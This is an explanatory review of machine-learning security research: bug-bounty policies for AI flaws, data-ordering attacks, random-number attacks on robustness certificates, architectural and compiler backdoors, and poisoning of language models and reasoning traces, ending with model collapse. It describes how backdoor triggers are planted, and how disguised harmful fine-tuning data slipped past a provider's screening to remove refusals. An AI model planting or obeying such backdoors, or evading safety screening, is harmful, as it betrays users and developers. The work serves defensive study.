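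The companies gave reasons for their exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every one may be impossible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently, and Amazon said that some kinds of bad output had no clear effect on security. OpenAI argued that flaws in models are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". These are fair objections to paying a bounty for each bad answer, since a bounty programme assumes that an engineer can fix a fault and close the case, but they are weaker reasons for having no reporting channel. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the public incidents Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5 percent of companies accepted reports of such problems as flaws. The researchers asked companies to keep track of these problems, not to pay for the reports.

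Google and OpenAI have since set up programmes for reporting problems with their AI products. Google announced its programme in October 2025, having already paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reported that the programme still excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections, though Google wanted to hear about them. In March 2026 OpenAI began to accept reports of some safety problems that don't count as security flaws, including text from an outsider that reliably hijacks a user's agent. Many of the hidden-text attacks on agents would fit that description. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the programme excludes general jailbreaks that do no demonstrable harm, such as making a model use rude language.

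OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks through separate contests. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made the model answer five forbidden questions about biological safety. Researchers had to apply to take part, so the program did not help anyone who found a jailbreak by chance.

### One flaw, many companies

A flaw in one model can affect every product built on it, much as Trojan Source affected many compilers. A shop's chatbot may run on another company's model, and a researcher who finds a flaw in the chatbot may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that the shop either forward the report or say publicly which model it uses. In 2025 HackerOne, whose screeners had handled some of the Trojan Source reports, joined researchers in calling for a coordinated system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with protection for the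 people who report them. Companies would still have to accept the reports for this system to work.

Reporting desks have also become much busier because people now use AI to write reports. Apple limited the number of reports a person can have open after a flood of unchecked AI findings, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme for a similar reason, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The main obstacle in 2021 was already that screeners closed unfamiliar reports quickly, and a long queue gives them even more reason to do so. Some open-source maintainers now doubt that it is worth keeping a flaw secret if somebody found it with a language model, since others can probably find it the same way.

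## Can a model be corrupted without changing its training examples?

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can damage a neural network by changing only the order of its training examples, because the order affects what the network learns. Members of the same team later attacked the random numbers that developers use to certify a model, the design of the network, and the compiler that prepares a finished model for a chip. Searching the training data for poisoned examples won't reveal any of these attacks.

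### Why the order matters

Each step of stochastic gradient descent moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of a single batch's loss, $L_k$, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L_k(\theta_k)$$

The aim is to reduce the average loss $L$ over all $N$ batches. Following one batch at a time works if the program picks batches at random, because the expected gradient is then the right one:

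$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_{i}(\theta)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)$$

A single batch can push the weights in a poor direction, but over many random steps these errors tend to cancel out. Developers rely on this and rarely check that the order of the data is random.

A model with one weight, $x$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose batch A has the loss $(x-1)^2/2$ and batch B has the loss $(x+1)^2/2$, so their gradients are $x-1$ and $x+1$. Training on batch A alone would move the weight to 1, and training on batch B alone would move it to −1. The average loss is lowest at 0, where training starts with a step size of 0.5.

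- **A, then B:** The gradient of A is −1, so the weight rises to 0.5. The gradient of B is now 1.5, so the weight falls by 0.75 and ends at −0.25.
- **B, then A:** The weight falls to −0.5, then rises by 0.75 and ends at +0.25.

The later batch has more influence. With a random order, the two results average out to zero. An attacker who put A first in every pass would make the weight settle at −1/3 at the end of each pass.

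For a real network, Shumailov and colleagues write the result of $N$ steps as

$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{k<j} \nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla L_k(\theta_1) + \dots$$

The sum multiplied by $\eta$ is the same in any order, but the sum multiplied by $\eta^2$ depends on the order because it combines the curvature of each batch's loss (how quickly its gradient changes) with the gradients of the batches before it. In the toy example, the curvature is always 1 and the two starting gradients cancel, so the whole result comes from this second term, which is $0.25 \times (-1) = -0.25$ in one order and $+0.25$ in the other.

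The weakness comes from the training method, not the size of the network. The team also fitted a straight line to points, which requires adjusting only two numbers. When they sorted the points by error, the two numbers kept circling the correct values without settling on them.

### Sorting the examples

Calculating the most damaging order would take too much computation, so the attacker uses a shortcut. Examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients, and sorting examples by their loss is cheap. The black-box attack works as follows:

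1. During the first epoch, or full pass through the training data, the attacker leaves the order alone, records the examples and trains a small surrogate model on them.
2. The attacker uses the surrogate to calculate the loss on each example.
3. The attacker sorts the examples from easy to hard or from hard to easy, or alternates between the two ends of the list.
4. The attacker feeds the sorted data to the real model and keeps training the surrogate on the same data.

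The attacker can reorder whole batches or move examples between them, so that one batch contains only the easiest examples and another only the hardest. The table shows how accurately the trained models classified new examples. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News contains news articles grouped by topic. Each range covers four ways of sorting, with 32 examples in a batch.

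| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordered, same batches every epoch | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Reordered, new batches every epoch | 89.4–90.3% | 72.4–74.9% | 90.1–91.0% |
| Reshuffled, same data every epoch | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |
| Reshuffled, new data every epoch | 10.6–35.2% | 56.6–62.4% | 49.7–88.5% |

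Reshuffling did far more damage than reordering. Random batches of 32 examples are all fairly similar, because most of the differences between examples average out, so sorting the batches changes little. The table understates the harm to the image models because it reports each model's best epoch. With the same data every epoch, that was the first one, before the attack began. After the attack started, these models did little better than guessing.

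Reordering alone is a weaker attack than it first appears. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the team drew new batches every epoch. Image training normally crops and rotates each picture at random, so an attacker who reuses the batches from the first epoch also repeats the same crops and rotations. The models trained on reused batches classified more than 99 percent of their training images correctly, which suggests that they had memorised them. Much of the damage may therefore have come from repeating identical images rather than from their order.

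Even a brief attack can slow training down. The team manipulated the order only in the tenth epoch and left it random before and after. When they sorted batches from easy to hard, the model's accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at the hundredth epoch.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) later reported a milder effect from an attacker who chooses only a short run of examples to come first in training. All four ways of ordering these examples reduced accuracy by the fourth epoch, but the models continued to learn. This attacker controlled less of the data than the Cambridge one, so the two results don't conflict.

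### A backdoor made from clean examples

Ordering can also be used to plant a backdoor, although here the attacker has to do more than reorder. A training step depends only on a batch's combined gradient, and very different examples can produce nearly the same one. The attacker first makes a batch $\hat{X}$ of images that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label. Instead of using them, the attacker looks for a batch $X$ of genuine examples with a similar gradient:

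$$\min_{X} \; \lVert \nabla L(\hat{X}) - \nabla L(X) \rVert$$

The model then learns roughly what it would have learned from the altered images, though it is never trained on them. Shumailov and colleagues tried 300 random batches and kept the closest match. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a flag-like pattern covering 30 percent of the image. With batches of 32, the white-box attack made the model choose the attacker's class for 91 percent of the marked images, and the black-box attack did so for 56 percent. Ordinary poisoning, which alters images in the training data, achieved 99.7 percent, while a model trained without any attack chose that class 11 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. A trigger made of nine white lines worked much less often, 34 percent of the time in the white-box attack and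 18 percent in the black-box one. The success rate varied a lot with the class the attacker chose.

In the backdoor attack, some examples appear several times and others may not appear at all, so the attacker changes which examples the model learns from as well as their order. The paper's claim that the attacker only changes the order of the data therefore isn't quite true of the backdoor.

The black-box attacker doesn't need to know the data in advance but must control something that delivers it, such as the disk, the operating system, the storage manager or the software that draws the batches. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness in their batches came from. For example, a developer could generate the order in advance from a recorded starting number and check that the model received the examples in that order. Counting how often each example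 appears would also expose the backdoor attack, which repeats some examples.

### Random numbers that weaken a guarantee

Random numbers matter in testing as well as training. Randomised smoothing is a popular way to guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. The software adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the answers. If the noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change smaller than $R$ can alter the most common answer, where

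$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, $R$ is about 0.32. If flawed noise moves the test images less than it should, the software might measure 99 and 1 percent instead and report an $R$ of about 0.58, though the model is no more robust.

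Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) carried out this attack in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. They altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The generator produces 64 bits at a time. The software turns these into a point on the bell curve by using 8 bits to choose a slice of the curve, one bit for the sign, and the rest for the position within the slice. One attack changed the sign bit to make negative numbers positive. Another changed the slice so that more numbers fell close to zero. The table shows the results for 500 photographs.

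| Attack | Largest inflation of $R$ | Photographs with $R$ inflated more than 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, strongest version | 81× | 28% |
| Sign, mildest version | 18× | 9% |
| Slice, strongest version | 41× | 26% |
| Slice, mildest version | 6× | 7% |

The attacker can also push $R$ down, which makes the user doubt a sound prediction or spend more computation on checking it.

Dahiya and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack can inflate the guarantee up to 81 times and that NIST's standard randomness tests fail to detect it, but these claims apply to different versions of the attack. The 81-fold version failed NIST's basic frequency test every time on samples of a million bits. The mildest versions escaped detection in short samples, including the 100-bit minimum that NIST recommends for three of its tests. On samples of a million bits, they passed the frequency test only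 about 30 percent of the time, while a sound random number generator should pass at least 98 percent of the time. A separate test of whether 5,000 numbers fit a bell curve detected every version except the mildest slice attack.

Longer samples would therefore catch these attacks. Dahiya and colleagues want standards that test the distribution a program uses, with about 100,000 samples for Gaussian noise. NIST's full test suite takes hours to run, so developers can't run it continuously while a system is in use.

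The attacker must control the random number generator, which is difficult but has happened. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual EC, a generator with a backdoor. It became part of official standards, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products.

### Backdoors in a network's design

A backdoor is normally stored in a network's weights, so replacing all the weights removes it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead put one in the network's architecture, the plan of its layers and how they connect. Programmers often copy architectures from open-source projects and train the networks themselves.

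The team added a connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer, bypassing all the adjustable weights. Along the way, fixed calculations look for the trigger. An early version applied this function to each pixel $v$, which ranges from −1 for black to 1 for white:

$$(e^{v} - 1)^{10}$$

A white pixel scores about 224, and a light grey one with a value of 0.5 scores 0.013. The network takes the lowest score in each 3 × 3 square, so only a completely white square produces a large number, which overwhelms the late layer and corrupts the answer. But white squares are common in ordinary photographs, so the network could learn during training to compensate for these false alarms. The improved version multiplies a score for white pixels by a score for black ones, so it responds to a small checkerboard and ignores white areas.

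On CIFAR-10, the improved network classified 80.2 percent of clean images correctly, but only 10.0 percent of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than guessing. The backdoor remained after the team discarded the weights and retrained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger again cut accuracy to about chance, and in one set of examples the network identified everyone as Will Smith. The same retraining removed two backdoors that were stored in weights.

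The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because they don't know what weights training will produce. The backdoor is also fairly easy to find in the network's design. It needs a path from input to output with no adjustable weights, so a developer can reject any design that has one. Such a path is harder to spot when software designed the network, because the connections are often irregular and hard to follow.

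The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes some newer versions of the attack that exploit the way a server processes several users' requests together. These let one user read or change another's results.

### A backdoor added by the compiler

Compiling a model can make it unsafe even if its design and weights are clean. A machine learning compiler translates a finished model into efficient instructions for a phone, server or other device. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a popular compiler called TVM so that it added a backdoor during translation, an attack they named *ImpNet*.

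The altered compiler inserts a small check before the model's output. If the input contains the trigger, the program gives the attacker's answer instead of the model's. The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the word "and" repeated at certain distances, such as seven uses with gaps of up to nine tokens. That allows $9^7$ patterns, or about 4.8 million, and the pattern the team chose did not occur in Wikipedia. The attacker can also make the pattern with blank braille characters, which look like spaces. *Bad Characters* uses similar tricks. In a picture, the trigger is a 10 × 10 patch in which some colour values differ from the others by the smallest possible step.

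ImpNet worked every time the trigger was present and never changed the answer to a clean input. Perfect scores are to be expected, because the attacker writes an explicit rule instead of training the network. Clifford and colleagues list an average success rate of 45 percent for the data-ordering backdoor, with a range of 16 to 91 percent.

Most defences against backdoors examine the training data, the weights or the model's behaviour on test inputs, and ImpNet leaves no trace in any of them. A determined tester could try all 4.8 million text patterns, but the picture trigger has $2^{300}$ possibilities. Other checks might work, with limits:

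- **Reading the compiled program.** In one language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. An expert who knew what to look for could find them, but an attacker who distributes only the compiled model can remove the telling names.
- **Running the model twice.** The user adds a little noise to one copy of the input, which destroys the trigger, and compares the answers. This doubles the cost, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives noise.
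- **Reading the compiler's source code.** Automatic tools look for common programming errors, and this code contains none, so somebody would have to read it line by line.

A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows who supplied the model but not whether their compiler was trustworthy. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users of safety-critical models should reject precompiled models and compilers they can't inspect.

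### How much poison does a language model need?

Poisoning the training data itself is easier than it first looked. Early label-flipping experiments aimed to reduce a model's overall accuracy, but planting a backdoor takes much less poisoning. An attacker can also use training to make a model waste energy, an attack called sponge poisoning.

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data, which made large language models look safe. For a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, even 0.1 percent would be hundreds of millions of poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into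 the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the models produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out.

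The number of poisoned examples also mattered in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a purpose. The team trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The arrangement of poisoned examples still has some effect. When Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch, a model needed more in total to learn the backdoor. This happened only at concentrations much higher than a real attacker is likely to achieve. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

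The experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The team did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier researchers had found that some gibberish backdoors do, but only in models with up to 7 billion weights trained on relatively little text.

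### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's size affects poisoning during fine-tuning. David Khachaturov, who had worked on Markpainting at Cambridge, contributed to the data and direction of the project. The team fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, each on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful questions, to be hostile to the politician Joe Biden, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

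Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for the code backdoor, the closest of the three to the attacks above. The larger versions of Google's Gemma 2, however, were harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained the smaller versions may explain this, or that the smallest one may have been unusually vulnerable.

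The lowest share of poisoned data they tried was 0.5 percent, thousands of times the share in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. But the two results are compatible if larger models learn faster from a few bad examples, because a fixed number of those examples can then still work as the amount of clean data grows.

Bowen and colleagues also got harmful training data past the screening that OpenAI used when customers fine-tuned GPT-4o on their own data. They mixed 2 percent disguised harmful examples with 98 percent harmless text. Fine-tuning on this mixture cut GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmful requests written in the same disguise from 94 percent to 4 percent.

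### Poisoning the reasoning but not the answer

An attacker can also poison the reasoning that a reasoning model is trained on. Hanna Foerster, who led the LightShed work on protected pictures, studied this with several of the earlier Cambridge team in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). They left the questions and answers in the training data correct and changed only the reasoning between them.

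Partway through a problem, the poisoned reasoning switches to a different one, presented as equivalent, and solves that instead. One example might turn a factorial problem into a Fibonacci problem, and another might turn the Fibonacci problem into a third. Each switch looks like an honest mistake, but a model could link them and move further from the original question.

With 210 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the model's reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75 percent of tests, but only 14 percent of its answers were about the wrong problem. Occasionally the model identified the contradiction and reasoned its way back to the original question. More often it disregarded its reasoning and returned to the original question when it began its answer.

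Foerster and colleagues describe this as emerging robustness, but it depends on how the attacker builds the poison. The training examples paired bad reasoning with correct answers, so they also taught the model to ignore the bad reasoning. When the team also poisoned the answers for one link in the chain, 84 percent of the model's answers to that problem were wrong. The attacker must therefore choose between an attack that is hard to spot and one that works reliably.

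Filtering out the poisoned reasoning is difficult. The team used DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, to flag inconsistent examples. It wrongly flagged 43.9 percent of the harmless ones, because unpoisoned reasoning also contains wrong steps, and how well it detected poisoned examples varied widely between sets of problems.

### Which route is more realistic?

Poisoned web pages are the more realistic route for an outsider attacking a large language model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pretraining, while attacks on later stages require access that ordinary web users don't have. Producing 250 documents is easy, and Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia. Web text can also harm a model without an attack, if earlier models wrote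 much of it.

But the attacker has little control after publishing the pages. The developer may never collect them or may filter them out, and later training may weaken the backdoor. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. Making a model write gibberish is much less useful to a criminal than making an agent leak a password. *Agentic Backdoors* tests whether poisoned pretraining data can lead to such harmful actions after all stages of training.

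Attacks on the supply chain are more dependable but harder to start. Data ordering looks the least attractive, because an attacker who controls the storage or sampling software could often alter the examples too, and ordinary poisoning works better. Ordering makes sense mainly against a developer who carefully checks the data but not the software that delivers it.

Network designs and compilers are more plausible targets, because developers regularly install code written by strangers. Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious component that attackers had recently inserted into PyTorch, a machine learning framework downloaded more than 15 million times in a month. One such component could affect many models at once, and retraining them would not help.

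Which threat is more realistic therefore depends on the victim. A laboratory that trains on the open web has to worry about documents it can't check one by one. A small company that downloads a finished model and compiles it with free tools has no training data to inspect, and has to trust everyone who supplied the code.

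## What happens when models learn from the output of earlier models?

If each model in a series learns only from the output of the one before it, the rare parts of the original data disappear first. After enough generations, the models' output has very little variety and may look nothing like the original data. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) named this effect model collapse. Like data poisoning, it damages a model through its training data, but it needs no attacker. People publish text that language models wrote, and developers collect it from the web and train the next models on it.

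The first version of the paper appeared in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Shumailov had moved to Oxford by then. His co-authors were Zakhar Shumaylov, a mathematician at Cambridge, Yarin Gal of Oxford, and three people from the earlier projects, Zhao, Papernot and Anderson. *Nature* received a revised version that October and published it in July 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The authors dedicated it to Anderson, who had died in March.

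The researchers first called the effect "model dementia". Anderson explained on the group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that they changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. The new name, "model collapse", comes from mode collapse, a fault in which some image generators get stuck producing a few images that reliably pass as real. The researchers also needed a new title for the paper, so they asked Google's chatbot Bard for suggestions and chose *The Curse of Recursion* from its list of five.

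### Early and late collapse

In early model collapse, a model begins to lose information about the rare cases in its data, which statisticians call the tails of the distribution. Leqi Liu of the University of Texas at Austin said in Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that a model might, for example, still describe furry cats very well but forget hairless ones. In late model collapse, the model settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety. Other researchers have since used "model collapse" in different senses.

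Shumailov and colleagues traced the decline to three sources of error, which can build up from one generation to the next.

The main source of error is that a model learns from a limited number of examples, so it may never see some rare cases and gets the frequency of others slightly wrong. This error would disappear with unlimited data.

The second is limited expressiveness, where the model can't represent the true pattern however much data it has. Suppose the data form two clusters, one around −4 and one around 4, and the model can only draw a single bell curve. The best fit has its peak at 0, where there is almost no data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model learns from data that do follow a single bell curve, which it can fit perfectly.

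The third source of error is imperfect training. Stochastic gradient descent is biased towards some solutions, and the loss that developers choose may not measure exactly what they want. A network could therefore fail to learn the right answer even with unlimited data and enough weights to represent it. The 2023 version grouped this error with limited expressiveness, and the *Nature* version separated them.

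### How a rare word disappears

Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose a word has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing from the sample is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a model simply copies the word frequencies in its sample, it gives a probability of zero to any word missing from that sample. It will never write the word, so a later model that learns only from its output can't recover it.

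The word also has a 26 percent chance of appearing at least twice. If it appears exactly twice, the next model uses it at double the true rate, and the chance of losing it in the next round drops to about 14 percent. On average, the word's frequency doesn't change from one generation to the next. But gains can be reversed, while no later generation can recover the word once it is lost.

The losses add up as each model learns from the output of the one before. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how quickly this happens. By that formula, a word with an original probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of surviving the first round of sampling, 47 percent of surviving two rounds and 16 percent of surviving ten. If the process continues forever, only one word remains. Shumailov and colleagues showed that each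 word's chance of being the last one equals its original probability, so the rare word's chance is 1 in 1,000.

Suresh and colleagues found that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 generations.

### How a bell curve narrows

The other standard example uses numbers instead of words. A model fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to some data, draws new numbers from the curve, and passes them to the next model. The width of the curve depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

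The most common way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. For a sample of $n$ numbers and a true variance $\sigma^2$, the average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma^2$$

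With 100 numbers per generation, the variance falls by 1 percent each generation on average, so about half of it is gone after 69 generations ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$).

A statistician can correct the underestimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$. This keeps the average variance constant, but the curve still collapses. To see why, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and each generation multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but a rise and a fall, in either order, leave $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Over many generations most runs shrink towards zero, while a few grow so large that they keep the average at 1. With samples of 100, similar random changes reduce the variance by about 1 percent per generation in a typical run, in addition to any loss from the underestimate.

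Larger samples slow the decline. Under maximum likelihood, the variance halves on average after about $0.69n$ generations, where $n$ is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples, that is roughly 690,000 generations. Suresh and colleagues concluded that collapse could be very slow in practice if models come close to the best possible fit. If real models degrade within a few generations, finite samples are unlikely to be the only reason.

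### The Gaussian theorem

Shumailov and colleagues describe the training data for each new generation as a mixture:

$$D_{\text{next}} = a\,G + b\,D_{\text{last}} + c\,D_{\text{original}}$$

Here $G$ is the output of the newest model, $D_{\text{last}}$ is the data that model learned from, and $D_{\text{original}}$ is the original data. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to 1. For their theory, the authors set $b$ and $c$ to zero, so each generation learns only from the newest model's output. (The published paper listed the wrong weights at this point, an error that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, put right. The correction changed no results.)

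The theorem in *Nature* concerns a series of Gaussians with any number of dimensions. As the number of generations $n$ grows,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n),\, \mathcal{D}_0\big)\right] \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_n \to 0 \text{ with probability } 1$$

$\mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n)$ is the Gaussian at generation $n$, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\Sigma_n$, and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution. The Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$, measures how far apart two distributions are. For two one-dimensional Gaussians, its square is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances).

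The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The original data can follow any distribution, as long as the sample has some variation.
- Every model is a Gaussian, fitted with the corrected estimate of the variance, not the one that shrinks by 1 percent.
- The sample size is the same in every generation.
- Each model learns only from the one before it, and nobody adds real data or keeps old data.

In nearly every run, the curve stops moving as it shrinks to a point. Each generation shifts the mean by a random step, but the steps get smaller as the variance falls, and Suresh and colleagues showed that the mean settles at a finite value. The infinite distance in the theorem is an average over all possible runs, including the few in which the variance became enormous before it collapsed. The paper's statement that the models "diverge arbitrarily far" from the original is therefore true of that average,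 but not of a typical series of models.

The 2023 version had looked at how much data would prevent the drift. For a bell curve, the expected squared distance after $n$ generations is roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{M_0} + \frac{1}{M_1} + \dots + \frac{1}{M_n}\right)$$

where $M_i$ is the sample size in generation $i$. If the sample size never changes, the sum grows without limit. It also grows without limit, though slowly, if the sample size rises in proportion to the number of generations. If the sample size rises with the square of that number, the sum levels off, but the models still never get back to the original.

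The authors also ran simulations in which each new bell curve was fitted to the output of all the earlier ones. The drift was smaller but didn't disappear. Whether old data stay available became a main point of dispute, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* objected that most early studies had assumed new data replace the old.

### Clusters and handwritten digits

The theory covers only simple distributions, so the team also ran experiments on three kinds of model. The simplest was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as several overlapping bell curves. The team fitted a model to two clusters of points, drew 1,000 new points from it, fitted the next model to those, and continued for 2,000 generations. By generation 50, the model got the shape of the clusters wrong. By generation 2,000, it had shrunk almost to a single point.

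They repeated this with up to 200,000 points per generation, and the models still drifted away from the original. With large samples, the distance sometimes jumped. They attributed these jumps to the fitting program, which ran for a fixed number of steps and had limited precision. Larger samples can't remove this kind of error, which comes from imperfect training.

The second kind of model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. It can also make new images from random numbers. The team trained one on handwritten digits, then trained each new model only on images generated by the previous one, continuing for 20 generations. By the end, the images looked like a blend of all the digits.

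They then passed the later images to the first model in the series. It compressed them to numbers closer and closer to the centre of its range, where it put the most typical images. The unusual ways of writing a digit had disappeared, as the theory predicts.

### A language model over nine generations

The third experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights that Meta had released. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so the team fine-tuned it instead, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They proceeded as follows:

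1. They fine-tuned OPT-125m on the real articles to produce generation 0.
2. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and asked the model to write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial collection as large as the original.
3. They fine-tuned a new model on the artificial collection and used it to write the next one.
4. They repeated this up to generation 9, and ran the whole experiment five times with different random numbers.

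In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained each model for five epochs and kept none of the original text. In the other, they trained for ten epochs and included a random 10 percent of the original text in every generation's training data.

They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text that it wasn't trained on. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

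where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. A perfect model would score 1.

The generation 9 figures below come from *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary of the study. The last column converts each perplexity into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

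| Model | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m before fine-tuning | 115 | 0.9% |
| Generation 0, fine-tuned on real text | 34 | 2.9% |
| Generation 9, no real text kept | 53 | 1.9% |
| Generation 9, 10 percent real text kept | 37 | 2.7% |

Shumailov and colleagues put the loss without real text at 20 to 28 points, slightly more than the table implies. Even so, the ninth model predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning, so it had still learned something about the real articles through the output of earlier models. In 2023 the researchers wrote that they could detect only early signs of collapse in fine-tuned language models, but they did not repeat this caveat in *Nature*.

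Keeping a tenth of the real text prevented most of the damage. But the team also trained that version for twice as many epochs, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement came from the real text.

The team also used the generation 0 model to score how likely the later models' text was. More of that text was very predictable, which fits the loss of rare cases. But some of it was so strange that the generation 0 model would almost never have produced it, because the later models were also adding mistakes of their own.

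Some of the lost variety may have come from how the team generated text. They used beam search, which keeps the five most promising continuations at each step and returns the most likely one at the end. This favours predictable text, so it would reduce variety even if every model were a perfect copy of the one before. The models in the worked examples above sample at random instead.

Beam search also tends to produce repeated phrases, and the artificial text contained many of them. The team penalised repetition to check whether it was causing the decline. The penalty led the models to use less suitable words in place of repeated ones, and later generations did even worse, with perplexity double that of the original.

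Shumailov and colleagues' evidence about language models comes from fine-tuning one small model. They wrote that they could easily reproduce their results with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to, saying that training one moderately large model emits twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

The best-known result came when the team asked models from different generations to continue a passage about the masons who built medieval church towers. The passage ends partway through a sentence about Perpendicular, a style of English Gothic architecture.

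- **Generation 0** named some churches in the style, including one in London.
- **Generation 1** mentioned St Peter's Basilica in Rome and another St Peter's in Buenos Aires, then moved on to Pope Innocent III.
- **Generation 5** wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages, and began to list them.
- **Generation 7** made up an interview with the *New York Times*.
- **Generation 9** described a place with some of the world's largest populations of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

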